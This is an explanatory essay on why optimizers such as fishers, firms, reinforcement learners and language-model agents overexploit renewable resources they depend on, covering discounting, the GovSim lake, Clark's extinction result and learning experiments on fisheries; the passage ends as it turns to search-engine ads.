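# Can optimizers learn not to degrade the environment they depend on?

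## What does it mean for an optimizer to degrade what it depends on?

Overexploitation means using a renewable resource faster than it can replace itself. Fisheries are the standard case. In its 2026 assessment, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classed 37.6% of fish stocks as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), and the sustainable share has been shrinking for years. The fleets responsible depend on those fish for their income. Economists have studied why people do this since at least the 1950s, and computer scientists now ask the same question about artificial agents. These agents can also depend on something they wear out, such as a server that slows under load or a body of users who leave when pestered. Even agents that are otherwise good at earning often don't learn to spare their source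 of income when doing so would earn them more over time.

### Optimizers, rewards and horizons

Here, an optimizer is any system that selects actions by how well they score on some objective, such as a person, a firm, a learning program, or a language model with a goal in its instructions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use the term more strictly, for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. By their definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in. A trained neural network may or may not be one, but the learning algorithm that produced it is. The broader definition is enough for asking who depletes a lake's fish, but the difference between the training process and its product still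 matters, because a training algorithm can select for restraint only if the benefits of restraint appear during training. A language model managing a fishery might work out those benefits from a written description of the fishery alone.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto lay it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over time. This can favor restraint, because an action with a low immediate reward may be the best one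 available if it leads to a state that yields high rewards.

Rewards in that sum usually shrink with delay. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each period of waiting, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". If each period is a month and γ is 0.9, a ton of fish a year away is worth 0.28 of a ton today; if γ is 0.99, it is worth 0.89. The horizon is how far ahead consequences still affect what the agent learns or chooses. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next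 step. Under that interpretation, an agent with a monthly γ of 0.9 behaves like a fisher who has a one-in-ten chance of losing the lake each month.

Training is often divided into episodes, which are separate runs through the environment. After each episode, a reset returns the environment to a starting state that doesn't depend on how the episode ended. This is harmless in chess, but an agent that depends on a stock may start every episode with a full lake, whatever it did to the lake in the previous one.

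### The lake

A renewable resource regrows at a rate that depends on its stock, the amount that exists now. The yield is the amount users take per period, and the maximum sustainable yield is the most they can take every period without shrinking the stock. Restraint means taking less now than one could, so that the stock keeps producing.

A small artificial lake makes all of this easy to compute. It comes from GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built to test whether language-model agents can manage a shared resource. Five fishers use the lake. Each month they decide privately how many tons to catch, the catches become public, and the fishers talk. The lake holds at most 100 tons. Whatever remains after fishing doubles by the next month, up to that cap. If fewer than 5 tons remain the lake collapses and never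 recovers. A run lasts twelve months. (Language models in the fishers' place have had mixed results: the best model of 2024 sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.)

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, puts the regrowth rule in one line. Simplified a little, with S for the stock at the start of a month and H for the total catch, it is

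next month's stock = min(100, 2(S − H)).

For the stock not to shrink, 2(S − H) must be at least S, so H can be at most S/2. The fishers can therefore take up to half of the fish in the lake each month. This limit is highest when the lake is full, at 50 tons a month, or ten tons each. The 50 tons left behind double to 100, so the fishers can repeat this catch indefinitely.

| Left after fishing (tons) | Stock next month (tons) | Regrowth (tons) |
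|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 (collapse) | none |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Degrading the lake means leaving it able to yield less in future than it could before. Catching 50 tons from a full lake does not degrade it, because this halves the stock for only a few weeks and does not reduce later catches. Regrowth peaks when the lake is half full after fishing, so leaving more than 50 tons in the water is wasteful. In the standard logistic model of a fish population, growth also peaks at half of capacity for a similar reason, since a small stock has few breeders and a large one runs out of room.

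Slight overfishing is enough to empty the lake. If each fisher takes eleven tons a month instead of ten, the lake starts the second month at 90 tons, the third at 70 and the fourth at 30, and that month's fishing empties it. The group has caught 195 tons in four months. With ten tons each, it would have caught 200 and would still have a full lake. If all five grab what they can in the first month, each gets about 20 tons and there is nothing left to catch. If each takes ten tons a month for a year, each gets 120. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) computes the same figure for the best policy that all the fishers could share.

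The safe catch also changes with the stock. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) contains a conversation among five language-model agents after a first month in which four of them caught 10 tons and one caught 20. They agreed on ten tons each, reasoning that this would leave 50 tons, which would double to 100. That is correct for a full lake of 100 tons. But a full lake that has just lost 60 tons begins the next month at 80, and catching ten tons each would then leave 30, which would double to only 60. To keep the stock at 80, the agents needed to limit themselves to eight tons each.

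This kind of damage can be repaired. A lake that has fallen to 20 tons is full again after three months without fishing, so repairing it means giving up three months' catch. A lake below the collapse line never recovers. The FAO's threshold for overfishing in real fisheries is far above anything like that line. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* explains that the FAO counts a stock as overfished when its biomass is below 80% of the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield. For the lake, that would be anything under 80 tons at the start of the month. An overfished stock therefore yields less than it could, but it can usually still recover.

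### Damage that comes back and damage that does not

A fisher who takes too much will find fewer fish in the lake next month. Self-interest can therefore give the fisher a reason to hold back, but it gives none to a factory owner who poisons a lake that the factory never uses.

Self-interest can in principle prevent damage that comes back to the optimizer. Piatti and colleagues observe that "even a purely selfish agent" that considers its long-term reward has to balance what it takes now against what it can take later. The agent doesn't need to care about the fish or its neighbours. Making an optimizer more patient doesn't prevent damage that lands only on others, because the discounted sum above has no term for the poisoned lake. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 only changes the weights on the existing terms.

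An act degrades what an optimizer depends on if its consequences reach that optimizer, whatever kind of act it is. In one of GovSim's other scenarios, factory owners replace the fishers. Each pallet of widgets they produce pollutes 1% of the water in a shared river, and the clean water doubles every month, so the arithmetic is the same as for the lake. The pollution harms the factory owners because they need the river. If one of them had a private well, the same discharge would harm only the others.

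Economists make a related distinction between kinds of externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Dasgupta (1989), in *The Environment as a Commodity*, treats "reciprocal" externalities, where users harm one another, and "unidirectional" externalities, where the harm runs one way, under separate headings. These categories match returning and non-returning damage closely but not perfectly, because damage can return in part. On a shared lake, each fisher bears only some of the harm from their own excess catch, and the other four bear the rest. It is therefore better to think of the share of damage that returns, which can range from none to all of it.

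People can also change that share on purpose, through fines, laws or the design of a reward. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot collects empty cans in an office and earns a reward of 1 for each. Searching drains its battery, and if the battery goes flat, somebody has to rescue and recharge the robot, which then loses 3. Without this penalty, the robot would never have a reason to go back and recharge, since it could keep searching until the battery died and let the rescuer recharge it. The rescuer's trouble counts in the robot's objective only because the designers included a penalty for it. Researchers have proposed similar but more general penalties for side effects.

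### Four causes of depletion

An optimizer can run down its environment for at least four reasons, and we can't tell which one applies just by seeing that the lake is empty. All four assume that the optimizer is competent at its objective. An optimizer that can't do the eleven-ton calculation will empty the lake even if none of the four applies.

The simplest cause is giving too little weight to the future. A sole owner, meaning a single user who alone bears the later effects of present use, will take all 100 tons on the first day if γ = 0, even with perfect knowledge of the lake's rules. The owner is not making a mistake by their own standards, because they place no value on next month's fish. They would have to care more about later months to choose differently, and more information about fish would not change their decision.

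Training can also hide the consequences. A learner with γ close to 1 that trains in one-month episodes, each starting from a full lake, will learn to take everything. Its high discount factor makes no difference, because each episode ends before the empty lake can reduce later catches. The same policy would ruin a lake that nobody refills. Longer episodes help, but how the end of an episode is treated still matters. If GovSim really ends after the twelfth month, the group does best to catch 50 tons a month for eleven months and then all 100, for a total of 650 tons instead of 600. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the twelve-month limit as a reset and have their agents learn the value of fishing indefinitely, which removes the incentive to empty the lake in the last month.

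Even patient, well-informed users can overharvest a resource when they share the resulting losses with others. Once a month's fishing has left 50 tons or fewer in the lake, taking one more ton means two tons fewer next month. A sole owner bears that whole loss. If five fishers split next month's loss equally, the one who took the extra ton gains 1 ton and loses 0.4. Somanathan (2016) describes the standard economic model as a game in which each user benefits from harvesting but harms the rest, so they harvest too much. Such a stock is a common-pool resource, meaning that many can draw on it and what one takes is lost to the others. The FAO's Manuel Barange told Mongabay that the biggest problem in world fisheries is insufficient management, more than illegal fishing. That is roughly what one would expect if shared losses cause much of the overfishing, although weak management could equally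 reflect governments with short horizons.

Last, the damage may never affect the agent. A sole owner with γ near 1, trained on one unbroken run in which it can observe every consequence, still poisons the neighbouring lake if doing so saves any money. Making this owner more patient or better informed would not protect the neighbours, and a more capable optimizer would only be better at finding ways to save money like this.

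## When is it worth a sole owner's while to preserve a resource?

A sole owner with secure possession gets the full benefit of leaving fish to grow, because nobody else can take them first. Whether preserving the stock is worthwhile then depends mostly on how fast it grows and how much weight the owner gives to later catches. In the GovSim lake, a ton left behind becomes two tons next month, unless the lake fills up first. If the owner values one ton next month as much as γ tons today, those two tons are worth 2γ tons today, so leaving the ton is worthwhile if γ is above one half.

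Comparing total discounted catches gives the same answer. Starting from a full lake, an owner who takes 50 tons a month forever gets 50 + 50γ + 50γ² + … = 50/(1 − γ), while one who empties the lake at once gets 100 tons. The steady catch is worth 500 tons at γ = 0.9 but only about 83 at γ = 0.4. No intermediate plan beats the better of these two. Above the collapse line, each ton left in the lake doubles, up to the fiftieth, and further tons add nothing, so an owner who has reason to leave some fish has reason to leave 50 tons.

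Most real stocks take longer than a month to double, and their growth slows gradually as they get larger. The owner has to choose how much to leave unharvested.

### The marginal-growth rule

Suppose that fishing costs nothing and every ton sells for the same price. Let S now stand for the stock left after a period's fishing, and G(S) for the amount it grows before the next. Leaving one more ton costs the owner a ton today. Next period the owner has that ton back, plus the extra growth it caused, G′(S), which is the marginal growth rate. So it pays to leave more fish as long as γ(1 + G′(S)) is greater than 1, and the best stock is the one at which

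G′(S) = 1/γ − 1.

The right-hand side is the discount rate, the lowest return per period for which the owner will wait. It is about 1% for γ = 0.99 and 11% for γ = 0.9. The rule treats fish as capital, so the owner adds to the stock until the last ton earns no more than the discount rate. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, trace this view to the economist Anthony Scott, who wrote in 1954 that conserving a natural resource is a form of investment.

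For logistic growth, G(S) = rS(1 − S/K), where K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The marginal growth rate is then r(1 − 2S/K). Setting this equal to the discount rate and solving for S gives the best stock:

S* = (K/2)(1 − (1/γ − 1)/r).

*Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (Strulik, 2017) derives the same formula in continuous time. As γ approaches 1, S* approaches K/2, the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. S* falls as γ falls, and reaches zero at γ = 1/(1 + r), where the discount rate equals r.

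The table applies the formula to a full lake of 100 tons with r = 0.2 a year. The last two columns give the present value, in tons, of the best plan and of a plan that always leaves 50 tons. Emptying the lake at once is worth 100 tons in every row.

| γ per year | Discount rate | Best stock to leave (tons) | Yearly catch afterwards (tons) | Value of best plan | Value of leaving 50 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
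| 0.99 | 1.0% | 47.5 | 5.0 | 546 | 545 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 36.8 | 4.7 | 152 | 145 |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 22.2 | 3.5 | 109 | 95 |
| 0.85 | 17.6% | 5.9 | 1.1 | 100.4 | 78 |
| 0.80 | 25.0% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 |

The owner does best to preserve some fish only if the discount factor γ is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Even at γ = 0.9, the owner does best to keep the stock at less than half the level that supports the maximum yield. The FAO would call such a stock overfished. At that discount factor, emptying the lake is worth slightly more than managing it for maximum yield.

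The discount factor and the growth rate have to refer to the same period. Even with γ = 0.99, a learning agent that acts once a day multiplies the value of a catch a year away by 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.03, so its best policy for this lake is to empty it.

### Clark's result

In a 1962 study of Pacific halibut, James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. The mathematician Colin Clark disputed this in 1971, and in two 1973 articles he showed that an owner who maximizes profit could deliberately drive a species to the brink of extinction, which Munro and Sumaila call "the ultimate in asset stripping". When harvesting costs don't depend on the stock, extinction is optimal for the owner if the discount rate exceeds r and the last fish still sells for more than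 it costs to catch. The bottom row of the table is an example.

Munro and Sumaila recall that the articles caused a stir, but many economists treated the result as a theoretical curiosity. The result extends the case of the owner with γ = 0 to owners who value later catches. With γ = 0.8, emptying the lake is still optimal, so better optimization would only help the owner find that strategy sooner. An incompetent owner might leave some fish behind by accident, but training would correct this.

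Greater patience would save the stock, and so could an objective that places some value on living fish. Munro and Sumaila mention existence value, the value people place on a species continuing to exist. It can lead a public manager to harvest less, but private owners usually give it little weight because the benefit is spread over everyone.

### Costs that rise as the stock thins

Clark's result is weaker when fish become harder to catch as they become scarcer. Suppose a day's fishing on the 100-ton lake costs 20% of the price of a ton of fish, and the daily catch is one ton when the lake is full and falls in proportion to the stock. Catching a ton then costs 20% of its price when the lake is full, 40% when 50 tons remain, and 100% when 20 tons remain. Below 20 tons, each day's fishing loses money, so even an owner with γ = 0 stops there.

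Sinn (1982) argues in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* that extinction is never optimal if the species can recover from any size and the cost of catching a fish rises without limit as the stock vanishes. The rising cost means there is always some stock below which harvesting doesn't pay. Sinn was criticizing an earlier model by Vernon Smith, in which slow growth alone led to extinction. Smith had assumed that adding fishers reduces the catch per fisher even when the number of fish stays the same. That assumption kept the first few hours of fishing profitable however few fish were left.

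Rising costs give a patient owner a second reason to leave fish, because a larger stock makes every later catch cheaper. Munro and Sumaila's version of the marginal-growth rule adds this saving to the growth rate and sets the sum equal to the discount rate. With the costs above, the best stock at an 11% discount rate rises from 22 tons to about 45. At 1% it rises from 47 tons to about 58, which is above the level of maximum sustainable yield. Even at a discount rate of 100% a year, the owner would keep about 23 tons.

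The saving from cheaper fishing also explains why Clark's more rigorous condition for extinction is stricter than the one for constant costs. The discount rate must exceed 2r, and the last fish must still be worth catching. In Clark's model, the fish left behind return at most r through growth, and cheaper fishing adds at most another r, so their total return can't match a discount rate above 2r. For a species that grows by at most 10% a year, extinction would be certain to pay only at discount rates above roughly 20%.

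In real fisheries, these savings protect some species more than others. Some small ocean fish gather in dense schools that boats can find even when few schools are left. Sinn cites the Peruvian anchovy as a species for which the catch per fisher may stay high until the last catch.

Economists have disagreed about how often such cases arise. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, argued that fears of extinction under private ownership were "regrettably, not baseless". Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton, in a comment with the same title, replied that nobody can presume extinction, and that the most profitable stock may exceed the level that gives the maximum yield even when the stock grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate.

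Part of the disagreement was about the exponents α and β in these models, where the catch is proportional to (effort)^α × (stock)^β. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is not optimal at any discount rate, because taking a fixed share of the stock costs more and more per ton as the stock shrinks. If α + β is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal. According to Munro and Sumaila, who were parties to the dispute, the other side's own estimates of α and β for one fishery added up to exactly 1. That makes the danger hard to rule out, though one fishery doesn't show how common it is.

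### Stocks too small to recover

Rising costs protect what is left of a population only if it can still recover. Many populations have a minimum viable stock, such as the lake's 5 tons, below which deaths outnumber births. If fishing is still profitable below that level, rising costs won't stop it until the stock is already too small to recover.

*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that, if harvesting below the line is profitable, extinction is also optimal from any stock close enough above it, whatever the discount rate. Growth near the line is so slow that recovery can take arbitrarily long. The present value of waiting therefore shrinks towards zero as the starting stock approaches the line, while the value of catching everything now does not.

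How close a stock must be to dying out before its owner should take everything still depends greatly on the owner's patience. Suppose a stock dies out below 20 tons, and only the part above 20 tons grows, by 20% a year, until the lake is full at 100 tons. From a full lake, the owner can catch about 13 tons a year forever. With γ = 0.9, that is worth 133 tons, so preserving a full lake beats taking all 100 tons at once. An owner who starts with 25 tons should also wait for the stock to recover, but one who starts with 24 should take them all, because recovery would take more than 16 years. With γ = 0.99, taking everything would be better only if recovery took more than some 400 years, and for that the stock would have to start above 20 tons by far less than the weight of a single fish. Cropper's theorem therefore holds at every discount rate, but in a case like this it matters in practice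 mainly for stocks with impatient owners.

GovSim's lake has no such zone of slow growth at low stock levels, because even 5 tons left after fishing double to 10. A real stock can already be in that zone when a sole owner takes over, since, as Cropper points out, unrestricted harvesting by many users may have left it there.

### Benefits that depend on the catch and the stock

The simple rule also assumes that the hundredth ton caught in a season is worth as much as the first. If a large catch pushes down the price, the owner gains less from each extra ton and has a reason to spread the catch over time. But this alone doesn't save a slow-growing stock. In Strulik's model, an owner whose constant discount rate exceeds r never takes the last fish, but the stock still dwindles towards zero.

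In Cropper's model, benefits curve in this way and also rise with the stock. When the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, the best plan can depend on how many fish the owner starts with. It leads to extinction if the stock starts small, but it settles at a lasting stock if there are enough fish at the start for the advantages of plenty to make up for slow growth. Two owners with identical preferences can therefore treat the same species in opposite ways because they started with different stocks.

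*On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) shows that a strong enough benefit from the stock can justify conservation even if the discount rate is above the growth rate at every stock level. In its example, the marginal growth rate starts at 10%, peaks at 37% and then falls. With a discount rate of 10%, the owner stops fishing small stocks until they have rebuilt. At 45%, which is above the peak growth rate, the owner harvests small stocks to extinction but conserves larger ones.

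Raising the discount rate to 47% leads the owner to conserve medium-sized stocks but wipe out both small and large ones. In this example, a larger stock makes it less valuable to leave fish for next time. An owner with a very large stock would want to leave so few that the remainder would fall into the range where extinction is the better choice, so it is better to take everything at once. The example depends on a particular benefit function, but it shows that an owner can have reason to wipe out even a plentiful stock.

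### Uncertain growth and changing discount rates

When a fish stock's growth varies randomly from year to year, the stock may not be safe even if its growth beats the discount rate in the worst year. *On Risk Aversion and the Theory of Optimal Management of Renewable Resources* (Mitra and Roy, 2011) gives an example in which a small stock grows at least fourfold each period and up to eightfold in the best ones. The owner's discount factor, γ, is about 0.26, just high enough that fourfold growth makes leaving fish worthwhile. Without the randomness, the stock would rise to a steady level and stay there.

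When the stock's growth is random, the result depends on how strongly the owner dislikes an uneven income. If this aversion is strong enough, the stock shrinks in the worst periods whatever its size. Most periods are better than the worst, so the owner expects to be richer later and consumes some of that expected gain now. The stock recovers in good periods, but a long enough run of bad ones eventually brings it arbitrarily close to zero, which could wipe out a population that needs a minimum size to survive. Mitra and Roy prove this for cases where discounting offsets much of the stock's growth, so their proof doesn't show that the same would happen with a patient owner and a fast-growing stock.

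Strulik studies an owner whose discount rate starts high and falls steadily towards zero on a fixed schedule. This owner never drives the stock to extinction and eventually holds it at the maximum-yield level, even if the early rates are far above the stock's growth rate, r. Once the discount rate falls below r, rebuilding the stock becomes worthwhile. Strulik assumes logistic growth, under which even a tiny stock can recover. If the stock had a minimum viable size, heavy fishing in the early years could push it below that size before the discount rate fell far enough for the owner to conserve it.

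### Selling up and investing elsewhere

An owner can have a high discount rate without being impatient. Munro and Sumaila point out that the profit from a fish caught today can be invested elsewhere, so an owner who leaves the fish in the sea gives up the return on that investment. In *The price of whales*, the science writer Jeremy Cherfas applies Clark's argument to whaling: whales breed so slowly that a whaler makes more by killing all he can and putting the proceeds into another business.

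Suppose a 100-ton stock has r = 0.05, each ton is worth 1, and other investments earn 8% a year. Selling the whole stock and investing the money brings in 8 a year forever. Selling half leaves the stock at its most productive level and brings in 5.25 a year, 4 from interest and 1.25 from fishing. Even an owner planning for the next thousand years would therefore sell everything. A longer horizon protects the stock only if the owner has no better investment, as in GovSim, where the fishers have no other investments.

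Whaling history doesn't show whether the profit motive or competition between nations depleted the whales. Cherfas describes the so-called disasters of that history as rational responses to the profit motive, but whaling nations hunted the same whales, so each also had reason to take them before the others did. A forest under a single manager avoids this competition. Piazza and Roy (2015), in *Deforestation and optimal management*, argue that clearing a forest without replanting can be optimal even with well-enforced property rights and a long planning horizon, if the land is worth more in another use.

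The same reasoning applies to rebuilding a depleted stock, which means giving up profit now for a larger catch later. In the simplest model, the owner reaches the best stock size as fast as possible by fishing at full capacity when the stock is above that size and not at all when it is below. Norway closed its spring-spawning herring fishery for 20 years after the stock collapsed in the early 1970s. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later judged the closure a sound investment, though he said it took a lot of patience.

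Clark, Munro and the mathematician Francis Clarke showed in 1979 that the case for letting fish recover as fast as possible assumes boats can move to other work at no cost. If the owner can't sell the boats without a loss, idling them wastes equipment that is already paid for. Except after severe overfishing, the owner then does better to keep the existing boats working as the fleet wears out, and to let the fish recover more slowly.

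## Do single learners find the sustainable policy in practice?

A sole owner who knows how a fish stock grows can calculate how many fish to leave, but a learner without that knowledge has to find out from its own catches. In simulations that reward restraint, computer agents usually come close to the best policy with enough practice. People with exclusive rights to a simulated stock do worse, though not always because they take too much.

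Learners underestimate the return from restraint at first. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state. In its simplest form, the learner replaces this estimate after each action with the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate for the state it has reached. Suppose γ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and the learner can take either 50 or 100 tons from a full GovSim lake. If it takes 50 tons first, its estimate for that action becomes 50, because its estimates for the full lake that follows are still zero. When it then tries taking 100 tons, its estimate for that action becomes 100.

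The learner's estimate for emptying the lake is now twice its estimate for taking 50 tons. If it gets another full lake and takes 50 tons again, its estimate for that action rises to 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 140. Further repeats raise it to 176, then 208, and eventually to the true value of 500. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep emptying lakes, so these programs sometimes act at random.

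### A lone apple picker

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a simple video game in which the resource is apples. An agent moves around a grid, sees the squares ahead of it and to its sides, and earns a reward for collecting apples. A picked apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples remain within two squares. Once a patch is bare, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. (Agents can also fire a beam that removes another player for 25 steps, which is no use to an agent on its own.)

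The table shows the regrowth rule. The last column gives the present value of the replacement apple at γ = 0.99, the default in these experiments, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait (steps) | Present value of replacement (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 | 0.50 |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 | 0.83 |
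| 5 or more | 10% | 10 | 0.91 |

The agent loses little by picking an apple from a dense patch, because the replacement is worth almost as much as the original. The last apple in a patch is worth much more if left on the tree, because it gives apples a chance to regrow in every empty spot around it.

Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, where a player moving at random sometimes strips every apple. It was a deep Q-learner, meaning that a neural network produced its estimates. Its returns rose steadily during training, and it ended with a sustainable policy close to the best one. The timing made this easier to learn. With γ = 0.99 the agent's horizon is about a hundred steps, and an episode lasts 1,000, so an agent that strips a patch early has a long time to go without. (Groups of the same learners on a shared map can strip it.)

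### Fishing quotas and tipping points

Ecologists have run similar tests on models from fisheries science, where they can compare a learner with established harvest rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to set yearly quotas for a fish stock whose growth varies at random. The best policy in this model is constant escapement, which means catching everything above a fixed stock level and nothing below it. The agent started with no information about how the stock grows. Over 100 simulated runs, its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy, and it left slightly more fish in the stock. Its quotas were furthest from the best ones at very large stock sizes, which were rare in the simulations.

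They also gave the trained agent the record of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell sharply and catches fell only in proportion to it. For most of that period the agent would have set much lower quotas, and it would have closed the fishery once the stock was low enough. Nobody can tell whether the hake would have recovered under this policy.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used a second model to test the agent's restraint near a tipping point. An ecosystem slowly deteriorates as environmental stress rises, and at a stress of about 0.215 it drops suddenly to a much poorer state. It recovers only if the stress falls to 0.165. The manager earns more from a healthier ecosystem but must pay for conservation. The best policy for this model is unknown, so they compared the agent with a rule that exactly offsets each year's deterioration. This rule left the ecosystem close to the tipping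 point, and random variation eventually pushed most runs over it. The agent spent more at first to move the ecosystem further from the tipping point, and overtook the rule after about 200 steps. When the ecosystem collapsed, the agent usually paid for a rescue, though in 3 of the 100 runs it gave up.

Learned policies don't always beat simple ones. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) found that deep reinforcement learning did significantly better than constant escapement in its more complex fishery models. But another simple rule, which takes the same share of the stock each year, also did much better than constant escapement.

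*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test based on walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, Canada. The simulated population has 20 age classes, and about one year in forty produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The agents received only a noisy estimate of the stock's total weight and, in one version, the average weight of a fish. Training covered six million simulated years and took less than two hours.

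When the goal was the largest total catch, the two learned policies scored 250 and 249 over a thousand years. A standard type of harvest rule scored 253 after the researchers tuned its thresholds to the model, and 229 with the usual thresholds, which are based on Canadian government guidance. The agents had therefore learned to fish sustainably, but they did no better than a well-tuned simple rule.

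The learners had more to gain when only old, large fish counted toward the score, as they might for trophy anglers. In that case, the agent that observed the fish's average weight scored about 30% more than any other policy. After a year with exceptionally many young fish, it typically waited about eight years and then fished heavily.

### Learning from a single run

Six million years of practice is possible only in a simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gave several learners just one run of 500 steps on a logistic fishery, with no resets. The stock started full and had a growth rate r of 0.4, well above the discount rate of about 0.05 (γ = 0.95), so preserving it was clearly worthwhile. Learners could take at most 1.5 times the maximum sustainable yield in a step.

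The table shows how much less profit each policy earned than the best one, averaged over 20 runs. The percentages are approximate and are based on a total profit of about 935 for the best policy, which follows from what the fixed catch earned and how far it fell short.

| Policy | Profit lost | Share of best profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates growth, knows price and costs | 14 | 1% |
| Estimates growth, price and costs | 15 | 2% |
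| Q-learning | 275 | 29% |
| Fixed catch at half the maximum sustainable yield | 447 | 48% |
| Genetic algorithm | 706 | 76% |
| Maximizes immediate profit | 753 | 81% |

The two best learners assumed logistic growth from the start, so they only had to estimate r and the stock's maximum size, which they did accurately within about a hundred steps. The Q-learner had no such formula. Its table had 630 combinations of stock and catch, so it could not try each one even once in 500 steps. It still did better than the cautious fixed catch.

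The policy that maximized immediate profit emptied the fishery in about 15 steps and afterwards earned about a sixth of the best policy's profit. The genetic algorithm, which breeds new harvest rules from the more successful old ones, also collapsed the fishery in some runs. Its rules could only set constant catches, and one of its steps compared new rules with old ones by a single period's profit, which favours larger catches.

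Rawat designed the test to favour learners that start with the right formula, which real managers rarely have. Even with that advantage, a hundred steps would take a century for a manager who sets one quota a year.

### People with a stock to themselves

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, gave 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. On average they built 60% too much fishing capacity and held the stock 15% below its best level. Competition can't explain this, since each person managed their stock alone. Moxnes says the likely cause is misperception of feedback, meaning that people misjudge how their decisions will later affect them.

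Such a mistake is easy to make with an unfished stock. In the 100-ton lake with r = 0.2, a very patient owner would take about 50 tons once and then only 5 tons a year. An owner who sized the fleet for the first catch would soon have far too many boats and a reason to keep using them. Moxnes's subjects may have made a similar mistake.

Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, left out the fleet and varied what people knew. Each of 121 people made 100 decisions about how much to take from a stock that started at 1,000 units and grew logistically with r = 1.5. The instructions didn't mention fish, and later units counted as much as earlier ones. The best plan was to take 500 units first, then 375 each time until the last decision, and then everything left. Each person's pay depended on how close their total came to that plan's 38,125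 units.

Some people had a calculator that predicted how the stock would grow after any catch. Some saw the exact size of the stock, and others saw a figure that could be up to 25% too high or too low. Hey and colleagues also worked out what a careful strategy could earn with the same information.

| Information | People's average, % of maximum | Careful strategy, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and exact stock | 87 | 100 |
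| Growth only | 73 | 99.7 |
| Exact stock only | 66 | 98.6 |
| Neither | 40 | 85 |

They estimate that knowing how the stock grows added about 28 percentage points and knowing its exact size added 21. But missing information explains only part of the loss, because a careful strategy can do well without all of it. When the stock's exact size is known but not how it grows, the careful strategy lowers the remaining stock by 10% at a time for as long as growth keeps rising. When growth falls, it goes back a step and then tries steps half as large. After nine decisions it is already close to the best stock level, 500 units. People with the same information earned only two thirds of the maximum.

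Many subjects lost money by taking too little. Of the people with neither kind of information, half took almost nothing and kept the stock near 1,000 units, where it barely grows. Hey and colleagues suggest that these people thought a larger stock would always grow faster. Forty-five percent of all subjects alternated between heavy catches and periods of recovery, which is inefficient in this model. Only three people wiped out the stock early on. All three had the growth calculator but an inaccurate stock figure, and their last catch was smaller than the reported stock but larger than the actual stock.

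People's choices improved over the 100 decisions, but each person had only one run. Those who knew the exact stock but not how it grows lost 34% of the possible total, while Rawat's Q-learner lost about 29% with five times as many decisions. The two fisheries are too different for a close comparison, but the similar losses suggest that much of the trained agents' advantage over people comes from more practice.

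### A search engine and its users' attention

A large online firm can get much more practice than a person, because it can run experiments on its users. Google is close to a sole owner of its search page, since it decides how many ads to show there and bears much of the later cost if users stop clicking on them. Extra ads bring in more money immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Their willingness to click is therefore somewhat like a fish stock, in that the firm can deplete it or let it recover.

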